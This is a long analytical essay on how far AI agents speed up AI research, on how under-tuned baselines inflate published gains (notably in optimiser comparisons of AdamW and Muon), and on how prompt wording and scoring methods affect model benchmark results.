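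A laboratory is only roughly like a factory, because a researcher can sometimes answer the same question with a smaller experiment, while extra workers can't raise the number of car doors a press can stamp. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) acknowledges that a fixed supply of computing power would slow progress, but describes more efficient experiments as a plausible way around this.

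Tuning offers some evidence for this view, since most tuning methods exist to replace trials with reasoning. LLMTuna needed fewer trials than TPE, and µP moves the search to a small model. These savings eventually run out. In Ferreira and colleagues' longer searches, the code-editing agents did not clearly outperform TPE, perhaps because there was little left for either to find. Researchers who tune on a small model also still have to train the large one.

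Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research directly. They collected data on research computing and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how the mix changed with relative prices. They fitted two models to the same data and got opposite results. Labour and computing came out as substitutes in the baseline model, which counts all research computing alike, but as complements in the second, which counts how many experiments a laboratory can run at the scale of the best current AI models.

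The results differ because computing has become cheaper per calculation, but the leading AI models have grown much faster than prices have fallen. A laboratory can afford far more small experiments than it could in 2014, but a full-scale experiment costs more. Which model is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Four companies over eleven years also provide very little data, and an elasticity estimated from human researchers may not hold for AI agents.

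Small experiments seem to be informative for tuning but not fully reliable. Transfer rules and fitted formulas often work, but Marin's trial runs showed no sign of the loss spikes that occurred in the full run. Model size doesn't fully explain this, because one of the trial models was more than twice the size of the final one. A long run can also fail in ways that appear only after the point where a short run ends.

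The formula also treats labour and computing as separate inputs, but agents run on processors too. Some of Owen's interviewees said the computing that agents need, especially if they run their own experiments, could be an obstacle to automation. A laboratory with a fixed number of processors has to divide them between agents and experiments, so it cannot have "unlimited labour". More efficient models would ease this constraint because the same processors could run more agents.

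Specialists disagree more broadly about where the use of AI in AI research leads. *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues' report on a workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes both views. Some observers see the growing use of AI inside companies as evidence that full automation is coming and may bring rapid acceleration. Others see it as a mundane extension of existing tools.

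### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures from inside a laboratory. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It took two years to reach something close to what the two optimists among Owen's interviewees had expected within five.

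By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of agents a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Agents were running for 3.1 hours for every hour of human work. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

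Use has kept growing. The median reached $2,400 a day in October, according to a second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. The median doubled twice in a little over two months, from $600 to $2,400, which fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

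These figures measure input, and the production function shows that output may rise much less. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, 3.1 agent days for each human day would make labour 4.1 times what people alone supply. With fixed computing and equal weights, progress would be 1.6 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.3 times as fast at an elasticity of 2. An agent's day is probably worth much less than a person's. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

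The number of experiments per active experimenter also rose during 2026, along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In August it was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI says its computing supply also grew a lot over the same period, so nobody can tell from this how many of the extra experiments were due to agents. To estimate the elasticity, one would want data from a case where labour grew and computing didn't.

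Something like the reverse happened in August, when OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its newest class of model, for security reasons. In the following week, the processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra fell by 59.2%, while those for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other uses for the processors, as we would expect if computing is scarce. But we can't tell from the allocation figures how valuable those other experiments were.

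The November figures on success show large differences between tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates for tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents had a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring is the closest of these tasks to tuning, since it involves watching losses and noticing problems. If monitoring took up a tenth of a researcher's time, an agent that handled 79% of it would speed up the whole job by at most 1.09 times. The gain would be smaller in practice because somebody would have to identify the 21% that failed.

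The success rates depend on which tasks people hand over. Researchers probably hold back tasks they expect agents to fail, so the rates are higher than they would be for all research work. Researchers also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, so the rise since March may understate the progress. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI system to classify the outcomes and left out uncertain cases.

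Some human work has gone away. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. This saves people time, but it doesn't show how much faster the research goes.

People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced, but this is weak evidence about how much they contribute to planning, because plans take fewer words than training scripts. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It also expects that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. It thinks agents are already speeding up its research meaningfully,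 though by less than usage figures would suggest.

### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google DeepMind reached a more cautious conclusion in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research and development, though some components were becoming automated while people remained involved. According to Decrypt's article on the report, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. An internal index of the models' capabilities had risen steadily, and Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend. The company attributed this to more computing and organisational investment.

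This is what Amdahl's law predicts when a large change in one part of the work has little effect on the whole. It is also better evidence than OpenAI's spending figures, because it concerns what the research produced. AI may still have contributed, even though the index is steady. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress would slow down unless the effort behind it grew, and agents may be supplying some of that extra effort.

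Several weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The term here means that AI systems help people design, train and debug their successors, which is a weaker claim than that AI improves itself without people.

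The two statements may both be true. A factor can be major without having raised the rate of progress above its old trend, and more frequent model releases need not be larger advances. The situation may also have changed between the October report's data and the interview. But the report deserves more weight until Google publishes newer figures, because it was a formal assessment and Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement of how much faster the work had become.

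## How much of a published improvement comes from better tuning

The speed of AI research is hard to measure partly because it is hard to tell whether a new method is better than the one it replaces. A typical paper compares the new method's best score with a baseline's. If the researchers tuned their method for weeks but copied the baseline's settings from an older paper, part of the difference comes from the tuning. Several teams have repeated such comparisons, tuning both methods carefully, and often most of the published gain disappeared.

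### Why more trials give a better best score

Suppose two methods are equally good. Every trial of either one gives a score from the same normal distribution, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the researchers report the best. The expected best of $n$ trials is

$$\mu + \sigma e_n$$

where $e_n$ is the expected largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 10 trials lies on average 0.77 points above the mean, and the best of 100 lies 1.25 above it. A method that gets 100 trials therefore looks about half a point better than an equally good one that gets 10. It also wins ten times out of eleven, because any of the 110 trials is equally likely to have the top score and 100 of them belong to it.

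The returns from extra trials diminish quickly. Even with 1,000 trials, the expected best result is only 1.62 points above the mean, so giving a baseline ten trials instead of one removes much of the unfairness in the comparison.

Whether the winning score holds up in a rerun depends on why scores vary between trials. If they vary because of the random seed, the winner's score falls back to the average. If they vary because of the settings, the winner is a better model and will score well again, but the baseline would have improved just as much with the same tuning effort. Rerunning the best trial, as Google's guide suggests, therefore shows whether the score came from a lucky seed, but not whether the baseline was tuned too little.

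### Reporting scores by tuning budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report the expected best validation score for every tuning budget up to the one they used. They estimate it from trials that the researchers have already run:

$$\hat{E}(n) = \sum_v v \left[ \hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n \right]$$

Here $v$ runs over the observed scores, and $\hat{P}(V \le v)$ is the share of trials that scored $v$ or lower. Its $n$th power is the chance that all $n$ random trials score $v$ or lower, so the bracket is the chance that the best of them scores exactly $v$.

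If four trials score 70, 74, 76 and 80, the expected best for a budget of one trial is their mean, 75. For two trials, the bracketed terms in the formula are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the expected best is 77.0. This is slightly too low because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice. The average best score over the six pairs of different trials is 77.7. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that the original estimate is biased and derived an unbiased one.

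Which method is better can depend on the tuning budget. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of a logistic regression and a small neural network that sorted film-review sentences into five grades. The network's best score was higher, 40.5% against 39.8%, but the regression had the higher expected score with up to about ten trials.

They also used the method to estimate how much tuning had gone into older results. One paper had introduced a new model for judging whether one sentence follows from another and compared it with three existing models. Random search needed about 20 trials to match the new model's published score but only 2 to match that of the simplest baseline. With more trials, all four models beat their published scores, and their ranking depended on the number of trials. For a well-known question-answering model, matching the published score took 55 trials and 18 days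 on a graphics processor. The original paper reported no such search, so its developers had either done a lot of tuning or known roughly which settings would work.

Papers usually didn't report how much tuning was done. In a random sample of 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading conference on natural language processing, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

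The formula assumes independent random trials, so it doesn't work for hand tuning, where each trial depends on the last. Equal budgets can also be unfair to a new method because, as Dodge and colleagues point out, the usual search ranges for a popular baseline already reflect years of other people's experience.

### Early re-tests

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) re-tested three kinds of network that read text one word at a time. The LSTM dates from 1997. The recurrent highway network (RHN) and a design found by neural architecture search were newer and had better published results. Melis and colleagues gave all three the same number of weights and tuned six or seven settings for each with Bayesian optimisation, which took about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. The scores below are perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a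 standard collection of news text. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

| Network | Earlier published result | After equal tuning (24 million weights) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million weights) | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 (24 million weights) | 62.2 |
| Design from architecture search | 64.0 (25 million weights) | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest network, went from last place to first. Retraining with new seeds changed perplexity by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues regard a gap of 1.0 as reliable, so the new order is not due to luck. They think the RHN improved less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, which is almost unavoidable when developing a model. Some of the LSTM's gain came from details of its design, not from the hyperparameter search.

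On a second collection of text, a one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 with the settings tuned for the Penn Treebank. Tuning on the new text improved the score to 65.9, a larger difference than the gap between the best and worst of the three networks. On a third dataset, where the models predicted single characters, the larger LSTM and the RHN tied, and the third design was slightly behind.

*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) did the same for generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Researchers had proposed many variants with different loss functions. Lucic and colleagues gave seven of them the same architecture and ran a random hyperparameter search for each on four image datasets. With enough trials, most reached similar scores, and none was consistently better than a version from the original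 2014 paper. Repeating the experiments would take nearly seven years on one graphics processor.

In reinforcement learning, the choice of random seed alone can produce an apparent improvement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings but different seeds. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each, the two learning curves differed as much as if they had come from different algorithms.

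Papers on metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together, often claimed more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) reports that the newer methods were only marginally better under a common protocol, with the same network and the same automated hyperparameter search for every method.

The choice of search space can determine which method wins a comparison, even when both get the same number of trials. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) shows this for Adam and the simpler momentum method. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient plus a constant, which is normally small. If the constant is very large, the division is nearly the same for every weight, and Adam behaves like momentum with a different learning rate. A fully tuned Adam should therefore never do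 clearly worse than momentum. Some earlier comparisons had ranked Adam below momentum, but they had left the constant at its default.

### Ten optimisers against a well-tuned AdamW

The most thorough re-test of this kind concerns the optimisers used to train language models. AdamW had been the standard for years, although papers on ten rivals claimed that they trained models 1.4 to 3 times as fast, with eight claiming a twofold speedup. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a study done within the Marin project, compared ten alternatives with AdamW on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights.

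They first found that many papers had used a poorly tuned baseline. These papers trained AdamW with a recipe from GPT-3, which uses a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for small models. For a model of about 100 million weights, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW train up to twice as fast. Five of the papers that claimed a twofold speedup had used this recipe.

Giving every optimiser the same settings would not have solved the problem. AdamW worked best with a weight decay of about 0.1, while Lion, a similar optimiser, needed about 0.6. But tuning everything together was not affordable either. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, lists nine things to tune for a strong AdamW baseline, from the learning rate to numerical precision. Three values for each would make 19,683 combinations. Wen and colleagues instead proceeded in three stages:

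1. They started each optimiser from settings close to those in its original paper and varied one at a time. They kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and went round again until nothing helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data.
2. They picked out the settings whose best values changed with scale and retuned only those for six more combinations.
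3. They fitted formulas to the 12 results and used them to predict settings for models with 1.2 billion weights. A full search for AdamW at that size found settings only 0.003 better in loss than the prediction.

In one example, AdamW started at a loss of 3.298. Doubling the warmup to 2,000 steps lowered it to 3.282, and halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263. A search that changes one setting at a time can miss combinations that only work together, but this limitation applies to every optimiser in the comparison.

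Wen and colleagues measured an optimiser's speedup by how much more data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, so if AdamW would need 13 billion tokens and the other optimiser needs 10 billion, the speedup is 1.3. No optimiser exceeded 1.4, and the largest speedups were on the smallest model. The best optimisers were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW at 300 and 520 million weights, and about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The largest models trained with Muon averaged 66.98% on ten tests of language and reasoning, against 67.15% for AdamW, so Muon's lower loss brought no visible benefit on these tests. A formula fitted to these runs predicted that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion weights.

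The smallest claimed improvement, SOAP's factor of 1.4, held up best. SOAP's developers were among the few who had tuned their baseline separately. But careful tuning was not always enough. Sophia's developers had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW work best at an unusually low rate. With properly shuffled data, Sophia had no significant advantage in models with fewer than half a billion weights.

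Another benchmark from the same time, by Semenov and others, ranked two refinements of AdamW above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this mainly to batch size. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned runs used at most 100,000 tokens per update, while Wen's used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which favours optimisers that average over many steps. Both rankings may be correct for the batch sizes tested.

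### Why Muon's advantage shrank

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, disputed the conclusion that Muon's advantage fades with size. They tuned each optimiser on a model of 190 million weights, then adjusted the settings for larger models using a version of µP for the learning rate and making weight decay inversely proportional to width. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion weights. When they instead adjusted Muon's settings by a rule that works for AdamW, Muon's speedup at the largest size fell below 1.1 times.

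Small errors matter this much because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. By the same rule, the two changes that lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263 correspond to a difference of about 20% in compute, which is as large as the gain from many new optimisers.

Weight decay probably explains part of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues concluded that Muon needed only its learning rate retuned with scale, so they reused its weight decay from smaller models but refitted AdamW's. Qiu and colleagues found that scaling Muon's weight decay mattered about as much as scaling its learning rate.

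*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up by some of the original team. It introduced Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant, so those matrices don't need weight decay. At 1.2 billion weights, ordinary Muon was again about 10% faster than AdamW, but Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30% faster. At 8 billion weights, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. But the team chose the settings for both of those runs by hand, a weakness they had criticised in others' work in their first paper.

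Hyperball did not always beat a tuned baseline. In a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, Muon with Hyperball and a tuned version of ordinary Muon both took 3,325 steps to reach nearly the same loss. AdamW took 5,625, though that entry was a single run.

Another proposed improvement to Muon shows how a shared setting can create a gain. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that Muon trained up to 30% faster when its weight decay weakened along with the learning rate. Both versions had identical hyperparameters. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, repeated the comparison on much smaller models. With shared settings, the new version reduced the compute needed by an even larger factor, 1.52. After Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each version, the factor was 1.03.

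The shared setting made the product of learning rate and weight decay about five times too high for ordinary Muon. Both versions used too much weight decay, but the new one applies only 73% as much over a whole run, which accounts for most of its apparent gain.

A small advantage remained in all four pairs of runs with matching seeds. It grew with model size, from 0.0036 to 0.0051 bits per byte as the number of weights active for each token rose from 1.9 to 15 million. This trend is based on three model sizes, with only one seed for each of the larger two. The original experiments used models of up to 930 million weights and may have started from a better setting, so Xin has not shown that tuning accounted for 90% of the original 30% improvement. Ruling that out would require tuning both versions at that size.

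### Gains that survive equal tuning

Researchers tend to re-test claims they already doubt, so these cases probably exaggerate how much of a typical improvement comes from tuning. Muon is one method that survived re-testing. It collects a layer's recent gradients in a matrix $M$, whose singular value decomposition is $U \Sigma V^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each direction in which the layer could change. Muon discards $\Sigma$ and updates the weights along $UV^{\top}$, so weak directions get steps as large as strong ones do.

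In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) gave the optimizers AdamW and Muon 23 candidate settings each on two small language models and two image-classification tasks. They then trained the best setting for each optimizer on each task with five seeds, and looked at the test data only after fixing every choice. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs, by an average of 5 to 7% on language and 12 to 26% on images.

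That comparison used equal amounts of data. With equal training time, Muon still did better on images, but on language AdamW's validation loss, averaged over the run, was 3 to 7% lower. Computing Muon's updates took more than half of the training time, compared with less than a tenth for AdamW. This share depends heavily on the code and the size of the model, and earlier work that Wen and colleagues cite found that good implementations keep the overhead under 10%. The time results are therefore weak evidence about large models.

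Muon also suffered more from a small tuning budget. Akhtar and colleagues drew random subsets of the 23 candidates and measured how much worse the best of each subset was than the best overall:

| Candidates tried | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

With five candidates each, most of the penalty is gone. The figures depend on which candidates were in the pool, but they are consistent with the AlgoPerf result that Muon does best when somebody can tune it for each task. Kasimbeg and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which Muon and SOAP clearly beat AdamW on diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step.

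Nobody has published a comparison at the largest scales that tunes each optimiser separately. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained NVIDIA models of up to 72 billion weights on a trillion tokens or more. They gave Muon the AdamW baseline's learning rate, rescaled so that both optimisers made updates of the same average size. Muon reached a lower loss. With 30 billion weights and the same batch size for both optimisers, the model trained with Muon averaged 82.5% on mathematics tests, against 79.7% for the one trained with AdamW, and the two tied on coding. With 72 billion weights and twice the batch size for Muon, the Muon model did better on coding but worse on mathematics.

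The learning rates came from AdamW's recipe, so they probably did not favour Muon, and Qiu and colleagues consider this way of matching updates wrong for Muon as models get wider. The lower loss is therefore fairly good evidence that Muon's advantage persists at scale, but it doesn't show how large the advantage would be if both optimizers had their best settings. Even so, the language models GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 both used Muon, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

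Some papers now check whether their baselines were well tuned. *Frontier Learning* (2026), on choosing practice problems for language models that learn to reason, reports testing six learning rates on two of its baselines. The original rate was the best or tied for best, and no rate lifted either baseline above about 35% accuracy, well below the new method. The test covered one experimental setup and one seed, but it rules out the most likely form of neglect, a badly chosen learning rate. *FlexGrad* (2026), which introduces an optimiser of that name, reports tuning three settings for both FlexGrad and AdamW on a model with a billion weights. The losses were essentially the same, and the paper recommends FlexGrad because it tolerates higher learning rates.

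### What false gains cost

A weak baseline spreads when other researchers copy it. Each of the five optimiser papers that used the GPT-3 recipe could report a doubling of speed without improving on the others or on a well-tuned AdamW. Researchers who then try to explain why such a method works, or to combine it with another, may be studying an effect that would disappear with a different learning rate.

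Reusing stored scores causes a similar problem. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) reports retraining 19 of the baselines whose accuracies came from a public collection of trained models. On average, only about a fifth of the gain over the stored score remained, but cases varied a lot, and one apparent gain of 9.0 points became a loss of 3.9 points. The largest gains tended to be the least reliable, because a method looks best where the stored score happens to be too low. Choosing the most promising results for further work therefore means choosing many of the false ones.

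Inflated figures are also still repeated after they have been corrected. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, from June 2026, still describes Muon as about twice as efficient as AdamW. A developer who relied on this would plan for half the compute that AdamW needs. The same model would need 71 to 91% of AdamW's compute at the speedups of 1.1 to 1.4 times measured in the tuned comparisons.

Wen and colleagues think unreliable comparisons have reduced confidence in new optimisers and slowed their adoption. A developer who has seen several optimisers fall short of a claimed twofold improvement has little reason to try the next one, even if it does work and would save a quarter of the computing.

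Re-testing can take a lot of computing time, such as the seven processor-years for image generators, and it rarely gives researchers a new method of their own. Small models can take much less. Xin's study used 81 training runs on a single NVIDIA T4, a modest graphics processor, and its longest runs finished despite 19 interruptions because other users had priority on the machine.

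## How much results still depend on the wording of the prompt

Prompt templates are hyperparameters too, but re-testing one takes much less computing than re-testing an optimiser, because the model is already trained. With older language models, small changes in a prompt's layout could move a score by tens of percentage points. With the best recent models, wording matters much less on ordinary exam questions. Some tasks are still sensitive to it, though, and an agent's score can depend a lot on its instructions and tools.

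### One question in three layouts

An evaluator could reasonably present the same question with lettered options:

```
Which planet has the shortest year?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Give the letter of the correct answer.
```

or with capitals, digits and separators on a single line:

```
QUESTION - Which planet has the shortest year? || OPTIONS - (1) Venus (2) Mercury (3) Mars (4) Earth || ANSWER -
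```

or as an unfinished sentence:

```
The planet with the shortest year is
```

When the prompt lists lettered or numbered options, the evaluation program usually has the model write an answer and searches it for a letter or digit. If the prompt is an unfinished sentence, the program computes how probable each option is as a continuation and takes the most probable one as the answer. This is called likelihood scoring.

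Layout can change the answer because a language model computes the probability of each next token from all the text before it, including dashes and capitals. Suppose the model gives Mercury, the correct answer, a probability of 0.41 and Venus 0.39. A slight shift in these probabilities can put Venus ahead, and the model gets the question wrong. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.02, the same shift doesn't change the answer.

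Many prompts also contain a few worked examples, and the choice and order of these examples affect the probabilities. There are 201,376 ways to choose five examples from 32, and 120 ways to order each set of five.

Evaluation programs use different prompt templates even for simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares several for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. One popular program instructs the model to think step by step, another also specifies the format of the last line, and a third requests only the letter of the answer.

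### How much wording mattered for older models

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the format of prompts, keeping the instructions and worked examples the same. They wrote rules that generate equivalent formats by changing capitals, separators, spacing and the numbering of options. They tested three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Falcon and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks.

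With ten random prompt formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest gap, for Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, was 76. With 320 formats per task, GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Larger models and more worked examples did not remove the effect.

The gap between the best and worst formats overstates the effect of a typical choice of format. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, two random formats differ on average by a little over a third of the gap between the best and worst of ten, or about 2.7 points here. That is still enough to affect close comparisons. When one of the two larger Llama models led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least as much in a different format 14% of the time. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so using the same template for every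 model doesn't make a comparison neutral.

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested how rewording the instructions affected results across 20 models and 39 tasks. GPT-3.5 wrote the paraphrases and people checked them. The models' rankings often changed with the wording. On one task, T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of one version of Flan-T5 by 28% on average and raised that of a larger version by 46%.

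Some of these reversals are probably noise, since each paraphrase was tested on only 100 questions and the most striking pairs came from around 200 paraphrases. But the differences between paraphrases were statistically significant on 21 of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases.

Whether the user will tune the prompt can also affect which model is better. On a set of simple language tasks, models based on LLaMA matched those based on T5 when each had its best instructions, but did worse on average over all paraphrases of the instructions. A product developer can search for the best prompt, while an ordinary user is more likely to get results close to the average.

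### Prompts picked with examples that users lack

People often use a language model with a handful of worked examples because they have no large labelled dataset. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) pointed out that published results of this kind often relied on one anyway. Researchers would report accuracy "with five examples" after using many more labelled examples to choose the prompt.

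Perez and colleagues measured how much this helped. They gave nine models, the largest of them GPT-3, incomplete statements of fact such as where Dante was born, with about 12 candidate prompts for each kind of fact. They then chose a prompt using only five labelled examples. One method was cross-validation, which works as follows:

1. Put four of the examples in the prompt and hold back the fifth.
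2. Record how much probability the model gives to the correct answer for the fifth.
3. Repeat until each example has been held back once, and average the results over different orders of the examples.
4. Choose the candidate prompt with the best average.

Prompts chosen this way, or by a similar method, scored 5 to 7 points lower than the best prompts and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. Neither using up to 40 examples nor using more computation clearly helped. The loss is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers identified the best prompts by their accuracy on the test examples, which favours prompts that did well by chance.

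Ordinary hyperparameters had the same problem. ADAPET, a method for training on 32 examples, averaged 77.2% on a set of language tasks with the best of 16 combinations of settings. With settings chosen by cross-validation on the 32 examples, it averaged 73.0%, slightly below the 74.1% published for an older method.

Perez and colleagues also cite CLIP, OpenAI's image classifier, which was known for classifying images without any labelled examples of the task. But its developers had tuned the prompts and label names on 1.28 million labelled training images, and reported a 5% gain in accuracy from tuning the prompts. Perez and colleagues recommend that researchers list every prompt they considered and count all the examples they used to choose among them.

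### How much of the effect comes from rigid scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this apparent sensitivity came from how the answers were scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They compared the usual scoring methods, such as likelihood scoring and strict answer matching, with a second language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

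On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. The average correlation between different templates' rankings of four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave equally stable rankings, so a language model is not always necessary as a judge.

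The argument is weaker on GPQA-Diamond, where the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. When people checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, all 12 templates led to the same verdict on 73% of the questions overall, but on only 52% for GPQA-Diamond. The average score can stay stable while many individual answers change, because gains and losses cancel out.

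*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) found that the test setup had large effects on the scores of newer open models. Twelve models answered 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 combinations of template, option order and scoring method. Gemma4-31b, which led under standard settings, scored from 31% to 89%. The scoring method mattered most. Under likelihood scoring, gemma4-31b fell to ninth or tenth place, while mixtral-8x7b rose from eleventh to within three questions of first.

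Layout also changed which model won in a test that didn't use likelihood scoring. Gemma4-31b beat qwen3-14b when the options were labeled with letters, but qwen3-14b won in all six option orders when they were labeled with digits. Parupudi did not separate wrong answers from answers that the program failed to read, so rigid scoring may also explain part of this change.

### Exam questions and other tasks for recent models

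The best evidence that wording now matters less comes from reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt asked for the answer, another described an expert and a method for solving the question, and a third asked for only a letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% across the three prompts, and Claude Opus 4 scored between 97.8% and 98.0%. Shuffling the answer options had no meaningful effect.

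These models scored near the maximum, so their scores had little room to vary. But the score of a small model, around 57%, also varied by little more than a percentage point. A short test can easily exaggerate the effect of the prompt. On 77 questions, another small model's score rose from 53% to 70% when the prompt changed, but on the 1,037 questions its scores with the three prompts were all between 61.7% and 63.2%.

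Epoch AI found a similar result for gpt-oss, an open reasoning model. Its GPQA-Diamond score ranged from 74% to 80% with different prompts and sampling settings, but repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

Other tasks remain sensitive to the prompt. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a legal classification task in which about half of the correct answers were "yes". With the benchmark's standard prompt, which includes worked examples, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time. With a simpler prompt and no examples, the share of "yes" answers fell to 45.5%, and the model got 143 of 154 questions right. Anyone who tried only the standard prompt would have thought the model could hardly do the task. The problem appeared on several classification tasks but not on those that required applying a legal rule with several parts.

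A worked example can also help one model and harm another. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) tested models on calculations for electricity grids. Adding one solved textbook example raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error by 73% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 13%. Gemini was still more accurate, but Claude's average error fell from three times Gemini's to 1.5 times.

### An agent's instructions and tools

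An agent's results also depend on its scaffold, the software around the model that supplies instructions and tools, controls what the model sees after each action, and may divide the work among several copies of the model. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

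The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) suggests that the effect has shrunk on this kind of task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's published scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%. The comparison is rough because the survey lists fewer scaffolds for the newer models.

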